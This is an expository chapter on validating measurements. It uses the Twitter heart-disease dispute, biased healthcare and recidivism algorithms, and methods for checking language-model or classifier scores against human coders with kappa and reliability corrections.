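A well-known study of social-media language shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Earlier evidence suggested that hostility and chronic stress raise a person's risk of heart disease. In *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality*, Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) tested whether the same pattern held for whole communities. They matched 148 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 to 1,347 US counties, where more than 88% of the population lived. For each county, they calculated how often people used words from eight lists, including lists for anger, anxiety and positive emotions. They compared these frequencies with death rates from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which deposits narrow the arteries.

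The death rate correlated 0.17 with anger words and −0.11 with positive-emotion words. With income and education controlled, the correlations for the five negative word lists were between 0.06 and 0.12. These correlations are in the expected direction but small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variance.

The study's best-known result came from a different analysis, in which the researchers fitted a model to the death rates using all their language data, including individual words, phrases and 2,000 automatically generated topics. They tested it by *cross-validation*, dividing the counties at random into ten parts and predicting each part with a model fitted to the other nine. The predictions correlated 0.42 with actual death rates. A model with ten conventional factors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity, reached 0.36. Adding the Twitter language to these factors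 raised the correlation to 0.42, which was not noticeably better than the language alone.

The 0.42 correlation is evidence that tweets contain information about heart disease. It is much weaker evidence that any score measures hostility, because the researchers used the death rates to set each word's weight. The 0.17 correlation for the word lists is closer to a test of predictive validity, since their makers did not choose the words by looking at heart disease.

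In *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, Brown and Coyne (2018) reproduced the published figures and then tested the word lists against suicide. They argued that if the lists capture a community's psychological state, the lists should be at least as closely related to suicide as to a disease that develops over decades. They also split the counties into a northern and a southern half. The table gives correlations for five of the lists. Only the northern and southern figures control for income and education.

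| Word list | Heart disease, all counties | Heart disease, north | Heart disease, south | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Negative emotions | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Engagement | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides, even after controlling for income and education. The suicide figures cover only 741 counties, because the official database leaves out counties with few deaths, but the 741 held about 90% of the original sample's population.

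Eichstaedt's signed review of the critique appears in the journal PeerJ's *Review History* (2018). He objected that county suicide rates are a poor guide to a community's psychological health, because they depend heavily on altitude and on how rural a county is. When he and his colleagues controlled for these two factors, most of the links between the word lists and suicide disappeared, while the significant links with heart disease remained. They found roughly the same pattern as for heart disease when they used the number of mentally unhealthy days that residents reported in a telephone survey.

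Brown and Coyne were not surprised that the suicide correlations could disappear, since they had never believed that tweets predict suicide. They had argued that data like these easily produce spurious correlations. For example, they found that county death rates from assault correlate 0.55 with those from cancer, for no obvious reason. Eichstaedt, in *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, answered that hidden factors are possible in all correlational research, and that the critics should test the factors they suspected, since they now had the data and the code.

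Eichstaedt's argument about suicide is stronger. An outcome with strong causes other than the concept being measured is a fair test only after researchers have controlled for those causes, and the survey of unhealthy days measures how people feel more directly than suicide does. PeerJ's editor also found the evidence for heart disease stronger than the evidence for suicide. The critique's original title said there was "no evidence" that Twitter language reliably predicts heart disease, and the editor required a new title and conclusion.

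The difference between north and south is harder to dismiss. It is unclear why anger in a community should be associated with heart disease only in the northern half of the country. Eichstaedt called the role of geography an open research question. The results also depend heavily on single words. Eichstaedt and colleagues had removed "love" from the list for positive relationships because people mostly used it about things, not people. When Brown and Coyne removed "hate" from the list for negative relationships, where it made up 42% of all occurrences, the partial correlation with heart disease fell from 0.107 to −0.005. They had no access to the tweets, so they couldn't check whether people were using "hate" about things as well.

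The two sides also disagreed about noise in the data. Brown and Coyne point out that the recorded death rate from this form of heart disease was almost 14 times as high in one county as in another, while the rate for cancer varied by a factor of about three. They suspect that doctors differ in how readily they record heart disease of this kind as the cause of death. A few prolific users may also dominate the tweets from small counties. A common swear word and its variants appeared about 600 times as often per resident in tweets from one county in New York as in tweets from one in Washington State.

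Eichstaedt replied that noise makes it harder to predict deaths in unseen counties, so the model had succeeded despite it. This is true of random errors, but doctors in one region might record heart disease unusually often, and people there might also have their own way of talking. A model could then learn that region's vocabulary and correctly predict its inflated death rates. Splitting counties at random into training and test sets would not expose this, because neighbouring counties would end up in both sets. It would be stricter to fit the model in some regions and test it in others.

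Later work supports the finding that tweets can predict heart disease deaths. Brock (2018), in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*, reports that Eichstaedt's team repeated the analysis with a larger and more recent set of tweets, and that tweets again predicted deaths better than demographic data did. A separate team, Schneuwly, Grubenmann and colleagues (2019), tested the method in *Correlating Twitter Language with Community-Level Health Outcomes*, using tweets from 2014 and 2015 and heart disease deaths in 803 counties. Their version of the original topic model reached a correlation of 0.31, and a newer method based on sentence embeddings reached 0.46.

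But the newer method also worked for other diseases, often better. Its predictions correlated 0.73 with rates of diabetes, 0.68 with deaths from lung cancer and 0.72 with deaths from melanoma, a skin cancer. Schneuwly and colleagues explain the diabetes result partly by features of African American English, which are common in the south-eastern counties where diabetes is most widespread. For melanoma, the strongest predictors were words about outdoor activities. Neither explanation involves hostility. The researchers fitted a new model for each disease, so these figures are not placebo tests of the anger list. A placebo test would correlate the unchanged anger list with melanoma deaths, using the same controls as for heart disease.

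Brown told Brock that the success of the Twitter model was "in some way irrelevant", because the best predictor of a county's future heart disease rate is its current rate. That would be a strong objection if the aim were to forecast deaths. Eichstaedt replied that his team wanted to understand the disease, and for that purpose what the language indicates matters more. He told Brock that it was still unclear whether tweets reveal something specific to heart disease or an underlying factor related to most diseases.

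## Why predicting well does not show that the right construct is measured

Tweets can predict heart disease deaths without measuring hostility. Similarly, the invented hostility score could predict user reports because both are related to profanity. How likely this is depends partly on the size of the correlations.

### What two correlations imply about a third

Let M be the score, C the construct and Y the outcome. Suppose M correlates with Y at a, and C correlates with Y at b. To find out what this implies about M and C, put all three on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Then split M and C into a part that follows Y and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with Y:

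M = aY + m

C = bY + c

The leftovers m and c have variances 1 − a² and 1 − b². On this scale, the correlation between M and C is the average of their product. The parts that follow Y contribute ab, and the leftovers contribute their own covariance, which gives

r_MC = ab + r_mc × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r_mc is the correlation between the two leftovers. Knowing a and b does not reveal r_mc, which could be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between the score and the construct can therefore lie anywhere in the range

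ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, the range runs from −0.02 to 1. If both are 0.9, it runs from 0.62 to 1.

A measure M and a construct C can both correlate at 0.7 with an outcome Y and still be unrelated, because each accounts for only 49% of the variance in Y, and the two shares can be different. For example, if half of the variation in user reports on a platform came from profanity and the other half from hostility, and the two were unrelated, a score that measured only profanity would correlate at about 0.7 with reports. So would hostility, but the score would contain no information about it. This can't happen when both correlations are 0.9, because M and C would each account for 81% of the variance and the two shares would have to overlap. If a is the correlation between M and Y, b is the correlation between C and Y, and both are positive, then M and C are certain to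 be positively related only if a² + b² is greater than 1.

The hypothetical hostility score correlates with reports at 0.45. This guarantees a positive correlation between the score and real hostility only if real hostility correlates with reports at more than 0.89. The team can't check whether it does, because it can't observe hostility directly.

If M and C both correlate very highly with Y, they must also correlate highly with each other. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) explains this by treating a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A very high correlation means a small angle, so if M and C are both nearly parallel to Y, they must be nearly parallel to each other. A correlation of 0.7 means an angle of a little over 45°, so M and C can lie on opposite sides of Y, slightly more than 90° apart, with a correlation just below zero.

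The lower limits are worst cases. *When is correlation transitive?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that if the arrows point in random directions, two variables that correlate positively with a third also tend to correlate positively with each other. When the leftovers are unrelated, r_MC equals ab. However, ab is only 0.49 when both correlations are 0.7, and r_MC may be even lower, because a score chosen for how well it predicts Y may pick up causes of Y other than C. On the imaginary platform, if two posts attract the same number of reports, the one with less profanity must be more hostile. The leftovers are then negatively related, so r_MC is below ab.

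A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one. Suppose hostility correlated at 0.9 with some outcome, and a score meant to measure hostility correlated with that outcome at only 0.1. The score's correlation with hostility could then be at most about 0.52. But this is evidence against the score only if hostility really does correlate that strongly with the outcome.

### Ruling out a rival reading

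Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test X correlates 0.50 with sweating after a failed exam, which is consistent with X measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Even if proneness to anxiety also correlated 0.50 with sweating, its correlation with X could be anywhere from −0.50 to 1. Choosing between the two interpretations requires evidence on which they disagree, and repeating the study with more students would not provide it.

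| Evidence | Expected if X measures anxiety | Expected if X measures ambition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating at the threat of failing psychology and of failing mathematics | The two go together | The two go together | Correlation of 0.60 |
| Sweating at a threat to students' money | X predicts it | X predicts it weakly or not at all | Proposed, but no result given |
| Average X scores of diagnosed groups | Highest for patients with anxiety | No particular order | Anxiety highest, then depression, then "normal", then psychopathic personality |
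| Effect of painful shocks on thinking | Larger for people with high X scores | No clear relation to X | Correlation of 0.55 |
| Vocational aims | No relation to X | Related to X | Negligible correlation |

The mathematics result does not help distinguish anxiety from ambition, because an ambitious student would dread failing either subject. The results for patient groups, shocks and vocational aims support the anxiety interpretation. However, a tendency to react strongly to anything unpleasant would still fit most of these results, and evidence of this kind can rule out only the alternative explanations that somebody has thought of.

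A measure can also predict a related outcome too well. Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Cronbach and Meehl note that finding no difference between the groups would have seriously challenged the scale. But they expected only a rough match, because some people attend without enthusiasm and others stay away despite goodwill. A scale that separated the groups perfectly would measure little more than attendance. Similarly, children do better on intelligence tests as they get older, but a test item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect.

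### When the outcome is the poorer measure

The outcome can be a worse measure of the construct than the score, just as touch is a worse measure of temperature than a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who counts the dots in one figure of a drawing test as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and compares the count with a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. It isn't obvious that straightening a blotter is better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

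Intelligence tests went through a similar change. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a child's IQ score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid, and would ask what had misled the teachers.

A flawed outcome can do more harm when software is trained on it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that affected millions of American patients. Health systems used it to select people with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above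 the 97th percentile for the extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores were supposed to reflect how much care a patient needed. The program used a year of insurance records, excluding race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the program only against costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

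Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. This was because less money was spent on Black patients' care, on average $1,801 a year less than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poor transport, demands at home, distrust of the health system or doctors' prejudices may have limited the care Black patients received. The study did not establish how much each contributed.

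Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model learned to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns of the table show the share of all costs or conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

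| Outcome used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and on any one outcome the best and worst models were less than five percentage points apart. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled when the model was trained to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs. An overall measure of predictive accuracy would have shown little of this difference.

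The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, and kept the rest of the method the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the real gap could be larger. Cost was a poor choice for finding the patients who most needed care, though it made some sense because one aim of these programmes is to save money.

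### Arrests and crimes

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, based on information such as criminal history, associates and involvement with drugs. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some people who have committed no crime and never arrest many who have.

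Suppose that 40% of defendants in each of two districts reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, and they arrest nobody by mistake. The arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate defendants from the first district as twice as risky as those from the second, although they reoffend just as often. Testing the model against more arrest records would not reveal this error, because its predictions would match those records.

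In the best-known dispute about COMPAS, which concerned a different problem, the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) recount in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Except in special cases, a program can't meet both standards at once. Loftus and colleagues add that neither standard rules out bias in the recorded outcome. If arrests are a biased record of crime, a program could meet either standard and still reproduce the bias.

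Researchers found the care-cost error because the hospital had medical records as well as bills. Courts have no comparable record of unsolved crimes. Researchers could ask people about their own offences, but the answers would contain errors too.

### Using a score to test a theory

Social scientists often want to know what causes a construct or what effects it has. Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022), in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies*, reviewed 48 papers that used computational methods in three political science journals from 2018 to 2020. In 33 of them, researchers estimated a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for something unobservable, to test causal theories.

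Knox and colleagues call it contamination when a proxy responds to something other than the construct. They discuss research on whether local television stations changed their political slant after the conservative company Sinclair bought them. The researchers measured slant by comparing the stations' news with partisan speeches in Congress. If rural legislators and rural stations both talk a lot about farm subsidies, a rural station could appear partisan even when its coverage is neutral. Researchers could instead ask people to label the news while ignoring farming, but a model trained on those labels might still use farming words because they help predict the labels.

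How much contamination matters depends on the score's role in the theory.

| Role of the score | Main danger | What researchers can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | The outcome affects the score directly | Without this contamination, an association that remains after adjusting for common causes is evidence of an effect. Finding no association proves little. |
| Outcome | The suspected cause affects the score directly | Without this contamination, they can infer the direction of the effect if the cause shifts the whole distribution of outcomes one way. |
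| Common cause to adjust for | Adjusting for the score removes only part of the common cause's influence | They can sometimes correct the result if they know the score's error rates, but the corrections are fragile. |

Suppose the invented team wants to know whether banning swear words reduces partisan hostility. The ban makes people swear less, and because the hostility score correlates at 0.55 with profanity, the score could fall even if users felt and expressed as much contempt as before. The score's earlier success in predicting user reports would not rule this out, because reports might also fall when people swear less.

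Estimates can be wrong even when a score has no contamination. The invented score has a reliability of 0.80. If the other 20% of its variance is purely random, the estimated effect in a simple linear regression with the score as the cause will be about 80% as large as the true effect. Knox and colleagues also found that most papers did not account for the uncertainty in the model that produced the proxy, which makes results look more certain than they are.

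Knox and colleagues still think that imperfect proxies can often show whether an effect exists and its direction, even when its size is unknown. To draw that conclusion, researchers have to state and defend their assumptions about what else might affect the score, because high predictive accuracy does not show that those assumptions hold.

### Equal prediction and equal measurement

A team might try to rule out bias by checking that a score predicts the outcome equally well for every group. Under an influential definition in psychological testing, a test is unbiased if people with the same score have the same expected outcome, whatever their group. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, explain why this can be misleading. They prefer *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of the construct have the same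 distribution of scores in every group. Roger Millsap had already shown that a test can almost never meet both standards if groups differ in the construct.

An invented example shows why. Real hostility averages 40 in one forum and 60 in another. The hostility score works in exactly the same way in both, with a reliability of 0.80 within each. The best estimate of a post's real hostility lies between its score and the forum's average:

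estimate = 0.80 × score + 0.20 × forum average

For a post that scores 50, the estimate of its real hostility is 48 in the calmer forum and 52 in the more hostile one, because a score of 50 in the calmer forum is more likely to have been raised by error. If user reports depend on real hostility, posts with the same score will attract more reports in the hostile forum. The team could make the predictions match by subtracting 5 points from the score of every post in the calmer forum, but then equally hostile posts would get different scores.

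A similar conflict arises when people use a cut-off to select candidates. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, every candidate is good enough to pass, but errors in the test cause some to fail. Candidates with an ability of 1 have a 16% chance of failing, and those with an ability of 2 have a 2% chance, regardless of their group. In one group, 80% of candidates have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2, so about 13% fail wrongly. In the other group these proportions are reversed, and about 5% fail wrongly. The rates differ, even though equally able candidates have the same chance of failing, because more members of the first group are close to the cut-off.

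The effect can be large. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation, and selected the top 5% or 25% of candidates. The share of suitable candidates who passed was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the less able group. With less reliable tests, the share of passing candidates who were suitable differed between the groups by as much as 20 points.

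Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a measure is biased. The measure may still be biased, though, because the argument holds only if the groups really differ in the construct. In a real case, biased measurement might produce the difference in scores, and checking predictions against a single outcome can't distinguish this from a real difference between the groups.

### When prediction is enough

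Sometimes the construct doesn't matter. A platform that wants to know how many moderators it will need tomorrow can use anything that predicts user reports, including profanity. The care-cost program predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, so an insurer could reasonably have used it to plan a budget. The problem was treating its predictions as a measure of need. Prediction may be enough if the outcome is what people care about, it is recorded accurately, and future cases resemble past ones.

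Some psychologists thought that no one should ever claim more than this for a test. According to Cronbach and Meehl, Anne Anastasi argued in 1950 that a test can be objectively validated only as a measure of a specific criterion, and that any further claim is "pure speculation". Elsewhere in the same article, though, Anastasi accepted that a test can be interpreted through its relations with many kinds of behaviour, none of which has to be the main criterion. In 1954 Spiker and McCandless proposed an *operational* approach, which replaces validation with a list of how strongly a test predicts other observed variables. If a new test predicts the scores on an established one, the older test's results can be applied to the new test, which keeps the list short. This approach is attractive partly because anyone can check each entry without first agreeing on what anxiety is.

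Cronbach and Meehl replied that researchers can apply an old test's results to a new test only if the two are almost interchangeable. Even highly correlated tests can relate very differently to the same outcome. Suppose a new test correlates 0.90 with an old one, and the old one correlates 0.50 with some outcome. The new test's correlation with that outcome could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Even if the two tests correlate at 0.99, the range is 0.37 to 0.62.

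Their other reply is that a counsellor often has to judge how a person will cope with a situation that no study has covered and that may happen only once. Test X predicts sweating after a failed exam whatever it measures. But if it measures proneness to anxiety, the counsellor can draw on everything psychologists have learned about anxiety, which a list of past correlations doesn't allow.

A defender of the operational approach could recommend measuring the correlation in each new situation, which works well when results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, as with user reports. But someone who has to act before any results exist cannot do this and has to rely on a view of what the score measures. If that view is mistaken, they will apply the score to the wrong cases.

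## Testing convergent validity against human judgements

A successful prediction doesn't establish what a score measures, so researchers also compare the score with other measurements of the same construct. This comparison tests *convergent validity*. When the score comes from text, the other measurements usually come from people. The invented team expects its hostility scores to agree with the ratings of trained readers from both parties who use the same definition of hostility. The scores should agree more closely with these ratings than with user reports, because the readers rate hostility itself, while user reports are only a consequence of it. The readers' ratings are also measurements, so the team has to check their validity too.

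### Collecting human labels

Human coders and the model need the same definition, or a disagreement between them can't be interpreted. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) gives an example involving SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested language models against these ratings. One gave the model no definition of fluency, another used its own, and the third added irrelevant material to the original definition. They also used other scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and showed the model one or two summaries at a time. A low correlation with the human ratings could therefore mean either that the model judges fluency badly or that it had a different task from the raters.

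The invented team recruits coders from both parties and trains them on practice posts. The coders discuss their disagreements, and the team rewrites any rule that caused confusion. The coders then label new posts independently, without seeing the model's scores. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's suggestions changed the labels that people gave in subjective tasks. A model tested against labels influenced in this way can look more accurate than it is. The team must also test the model on posts that nobody used to improve the prompt.

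Choosing posts to label is harder when the category is rare. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) drew 1,000 election-related posts at random, about 1% of its collection, and collected five labels for each from crowdworkers. It cites simulations suggesting that 1% is enough if coders agree well. But people need to label enough posts of each kind, and sampling 1% of a collection doesn't ensure that. A random sample of 1,000 posts will include about 50 hostile ones if 5% of all posts are hostile, but only about five if 0.5% are.

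The team can get more hostile posts by labelling a larger share of those with high scores, as in this invented example:

| Score | Posts on the platform | Posts labelled | Labelled hostile | Estimated hostile posts on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 10,000 | 500 | 205 | 4,100 |
| Below the cut-off | 90,000 | 500 | 5 | 900 |

The score identifies an estimated 82% of hostile posts on the platform. Coders labelled 210 posts hostile, of which 205 scored above the cut-off and five below. Each labelled post above the cut-off represents 20 posts on the platform, and each one below it represents 180, so the score identifies an estimated 4,100 of 5,000 hostile posts. Without these weights, the share would be overstated at 98%. The weighted estimate is imprecise because the figure of 900 missed posts is based on only five labels. The 95% confidence interval for the number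 missed runs from about 300 to 2,100, so the share identified could be from 66% to 93%. Correlations need the same weighting, since they tend to rise when a sample has unusually many extreme posts.

Having several coders rate each post makes the average rating more reliable. If one coder's ratings have a reliability of ρ and the coders' errors are independent, the average of k coders has a reliability of

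kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the invented example, one coder's reliability is 0.44. The reliability of the average is 0.70 with three coders, and would be 0.80 with five and 0.89 with ten. The team settles on three because it would rather spend its money on more posts. It needs at least two labels on some posts to estimate the coders' reliability.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose 5% of posts are hostile, and a broken classifier flags none of them. It agrees with the coders on 95% of posts. *Cohen's kappa* exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

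κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the coders and the classifier each assigned labels at their usual rates, regardless of the posts' content. The coders label 95% of posts harmless and the classifier labels all of them harmless, so pₑ = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0, which means no agreement beyond chance.

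Now suppose a working classifier flags 50 of 1,000 posts, including 30 of the 50 that the coders consider hostile. Agreement is 96%, only one percentage point higher than before, but kappa is 0.58.

Agreement between human coders needs the same correction. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working independently. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders. For commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts on average, yet alpha was only 0.37. For gun control, they agreed on 72%, but alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41. The commercial category was rare, so the coders mostly agreed that texts did not belong to it.

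A drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common the category is. If two coders each label 80% of hostile posts and 80% of harmless posts correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of posts regardless of how many are hostile. But kappa is 0.36 when half the posts are hostile and 0.10 when 5% are, even though the coders are equally accurate in both cases. The team should therefore publish the full counts of agreements and disagreements along with kappa, and be wary of comparing kappas from samples with different shares of hostile posts.

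### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

The team can also correlate the hostility score with the coders' average ratings. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.60. Random errors in either set of ratings weaken a correlation, because they add variance that the two sets don't share. The usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The score's reliability is 0.80 and that of the coders' average is 0.70, which gives

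0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.60 / √0.56 ≈ 0.80

With these reliabilities, even a score that measured exactly what the coders were rating would correlate with their ratings at only about 0.75. The corrected value of 0.80 estimates how strongly the actual score and the ratings would correlate if neither contained random error.

With few labelled posts, the result is very uncertain:

| Labelled posts | 95% interval before correction | 95% interval after correction |
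|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

With 50 posts, the corrected interval includes mediocre correlations, a perfect correlation of 1 and impossible values above 1. These intervals should be even wider, because they treat the two reliabilities as known exactly. If the coders' reliability were really 0.50, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.95.

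It is easy to correct a correlation with the wrong reliability. Using the reliability of a single coder, 0.44, when the correlation was with the average of three coders would give a corrected correlation of 1.01. The team's figure of 0.80 for the score's reliability isn't ideal either, because it measures absolute agreement. Uniform shifts between prompts lower absolute agreement, but they can't weaken a correlation calculated with one prompt. If the reliability without these shifts were 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.78.

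More seriously, the correction assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the coders' errors. If both the model and the coders responded only to swear words, the corrected correlation between them would be 1, although neither had measured hostility. The correction also treats every disagreement between coders as random noise. If coders from one party consistently see hostility where coders from the other don't, the corrected figure hides a real difference in how people read the posts.

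Finally, 0.80 applies only to an error-free score, which nobody has. A moderator deciding about a single post has to use the actual score, so the team should also publish the uncorrected 0.60.

### Human labels in published research

Desai and colleagues examined how social scientists handle these choices. They screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, and kept those in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept as a number or category. This left 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled data in 47 tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

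| Practice | Tasks | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gave only a word or short phrase for the construct | 29 | 13 |
| The prompt gave a general, dictionary-style definition | 7 | 7 |
| The prompt gave a detailed definition, with rules on what to include and exclude | 4 | 3 |
| Researchers compared the scores with human labels or survey answers | 30 | 16 |
| Researchers compared the scores with another computational method | 16 | 12 |
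| Researchers reported no validation | 8 | 6 |

Researchers tested convergent validity in some form in 22 of the 27 papers, far more often than they tested anything else. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence.

The quality of the comparisons varied widely. The human coders ranged from subject experts to students and crowdworkers, and many papers didn't say who they were. Most studies used several coders, but five papers gave no figure for how well the coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. Researchers most often compared the model with the coders using percent agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for chance. One study checked 50 of its 68,000 posts. If 5% of the posts had belonged to the category of interest, the check would have included only two or three from that category.

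Comparisons with other software were often weaker. Seven papers used an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, a program that counts words from ready-made lists, and in five of them researchers didn't check whether the tool worked for their task. Researchers who had built or adapted their own tool always checked. In one paper, researchers used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most central to their question. Desai and colleagues suggest that skipping validation may be a matter of priorities, since those researchers clearly knew how to validate.

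Two people each coded half of the papers, and one then reviewed the other's work, so there is no measure of how well independent coders would agree on these categories. The counts may also miss checks that researchers did but didn't report. Still, the 27 papers are all the qualifying papers the search found in these journals, and most used the model's scores in their main analysis or set out to evaluate the model for a social science task.

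In a 2020 article in *Political Communication*, Song, Tolochko and Eberl simulated texts whose true categories they knew, and found that poor-quality human labels substantially increased the risk of misjudging an automated method. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't necessarily help. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025), which uses labels for 10,489 television advertisements, makes this point about later statistical analyses, which noise in the human labels can bias however many labels there are.

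### When coders have good reasons to disagree

After the coders label the posts, the team reads those where the model's score doesn't match the coders' labels. Some mismatches will be coder mistakes and some will be model errors. Others will come from ambiguous posts, such as this invented one: "Enjoy losing your health care, you voted for it." One reader sees a wish for harm, which the definition counts as hostile, and another sees criticism of a policy, which it excludes. The team has to add a rule or accept that both labels are defensible. It should also read some posts on which the coders and the model agreed, because they may have made the same mistake.

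Nakamura and colleagues found evidence that many disagreements come from the texts and the rules. They gave 13 language models the codebooks they had used themselves. In the seven studies where the three coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral-7B, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. When two coders gave the same label, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts where the coders disagreed.

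The researchers then rewrote one of the vaguer codebooks, which concerned the domestic politics of a country's adversaries. Alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had helped write the new rules, which may have made it easier for them to agree, but most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when some texts stay ambiguous. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 40 are clearly hostile, 940 clearly aren't and 20 could reasonably be read either way. The share of hostile posts is then between 4% and 6%. Because checking every post would take a lot of work, they estimate the number of ambiguous posts from disagreement among several models, then correct the estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

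Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when people and models differ. This is reasonable when a model agrees with the coders as well as they agree with each other, since a coder who dissents gets the same benefit of the doubt. But this standard is easy to meet when the coders agree little with each other. In the seven studies where coders agreed least, their average alpha was only 0.28, and every model except Mistral-7B exceeded it, scoring between 0.29 and 0.44. For emotive rhetoric, alpha among the coders was slightly below zero, so a model's agreement with any one of them would be almost no evidence that it measures the construct. Nakamura and colleagues note that the coders would probably have agreed more with training, but the study skipped the usual practice rounds and discussions to keep the comparison with the models fair.

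### When coders share a bias

High agreement can mislead too. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) point out that coders may agree because they have similar backgrounds, and that a more varied group might have read the same texts differently. They tested the effect of coders' backgrounds in an experiment in the Netherlands and repeated it in the United States. Participants judged what position, if any, each political statement took. People who knew more about politics were more likely to find a position in a sentence that didn't explicitly state one.

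Coders who read a position into a sentence that doesn't state one aren't obviously wrong, since a well-informed reader may correctly guess what the speaker meant. Researchers need different labels depending on whether they want to know what a text literally says or how it affects readers. If all the coders are politics students, they may agree closely on an interpretation that most readers would never reach.

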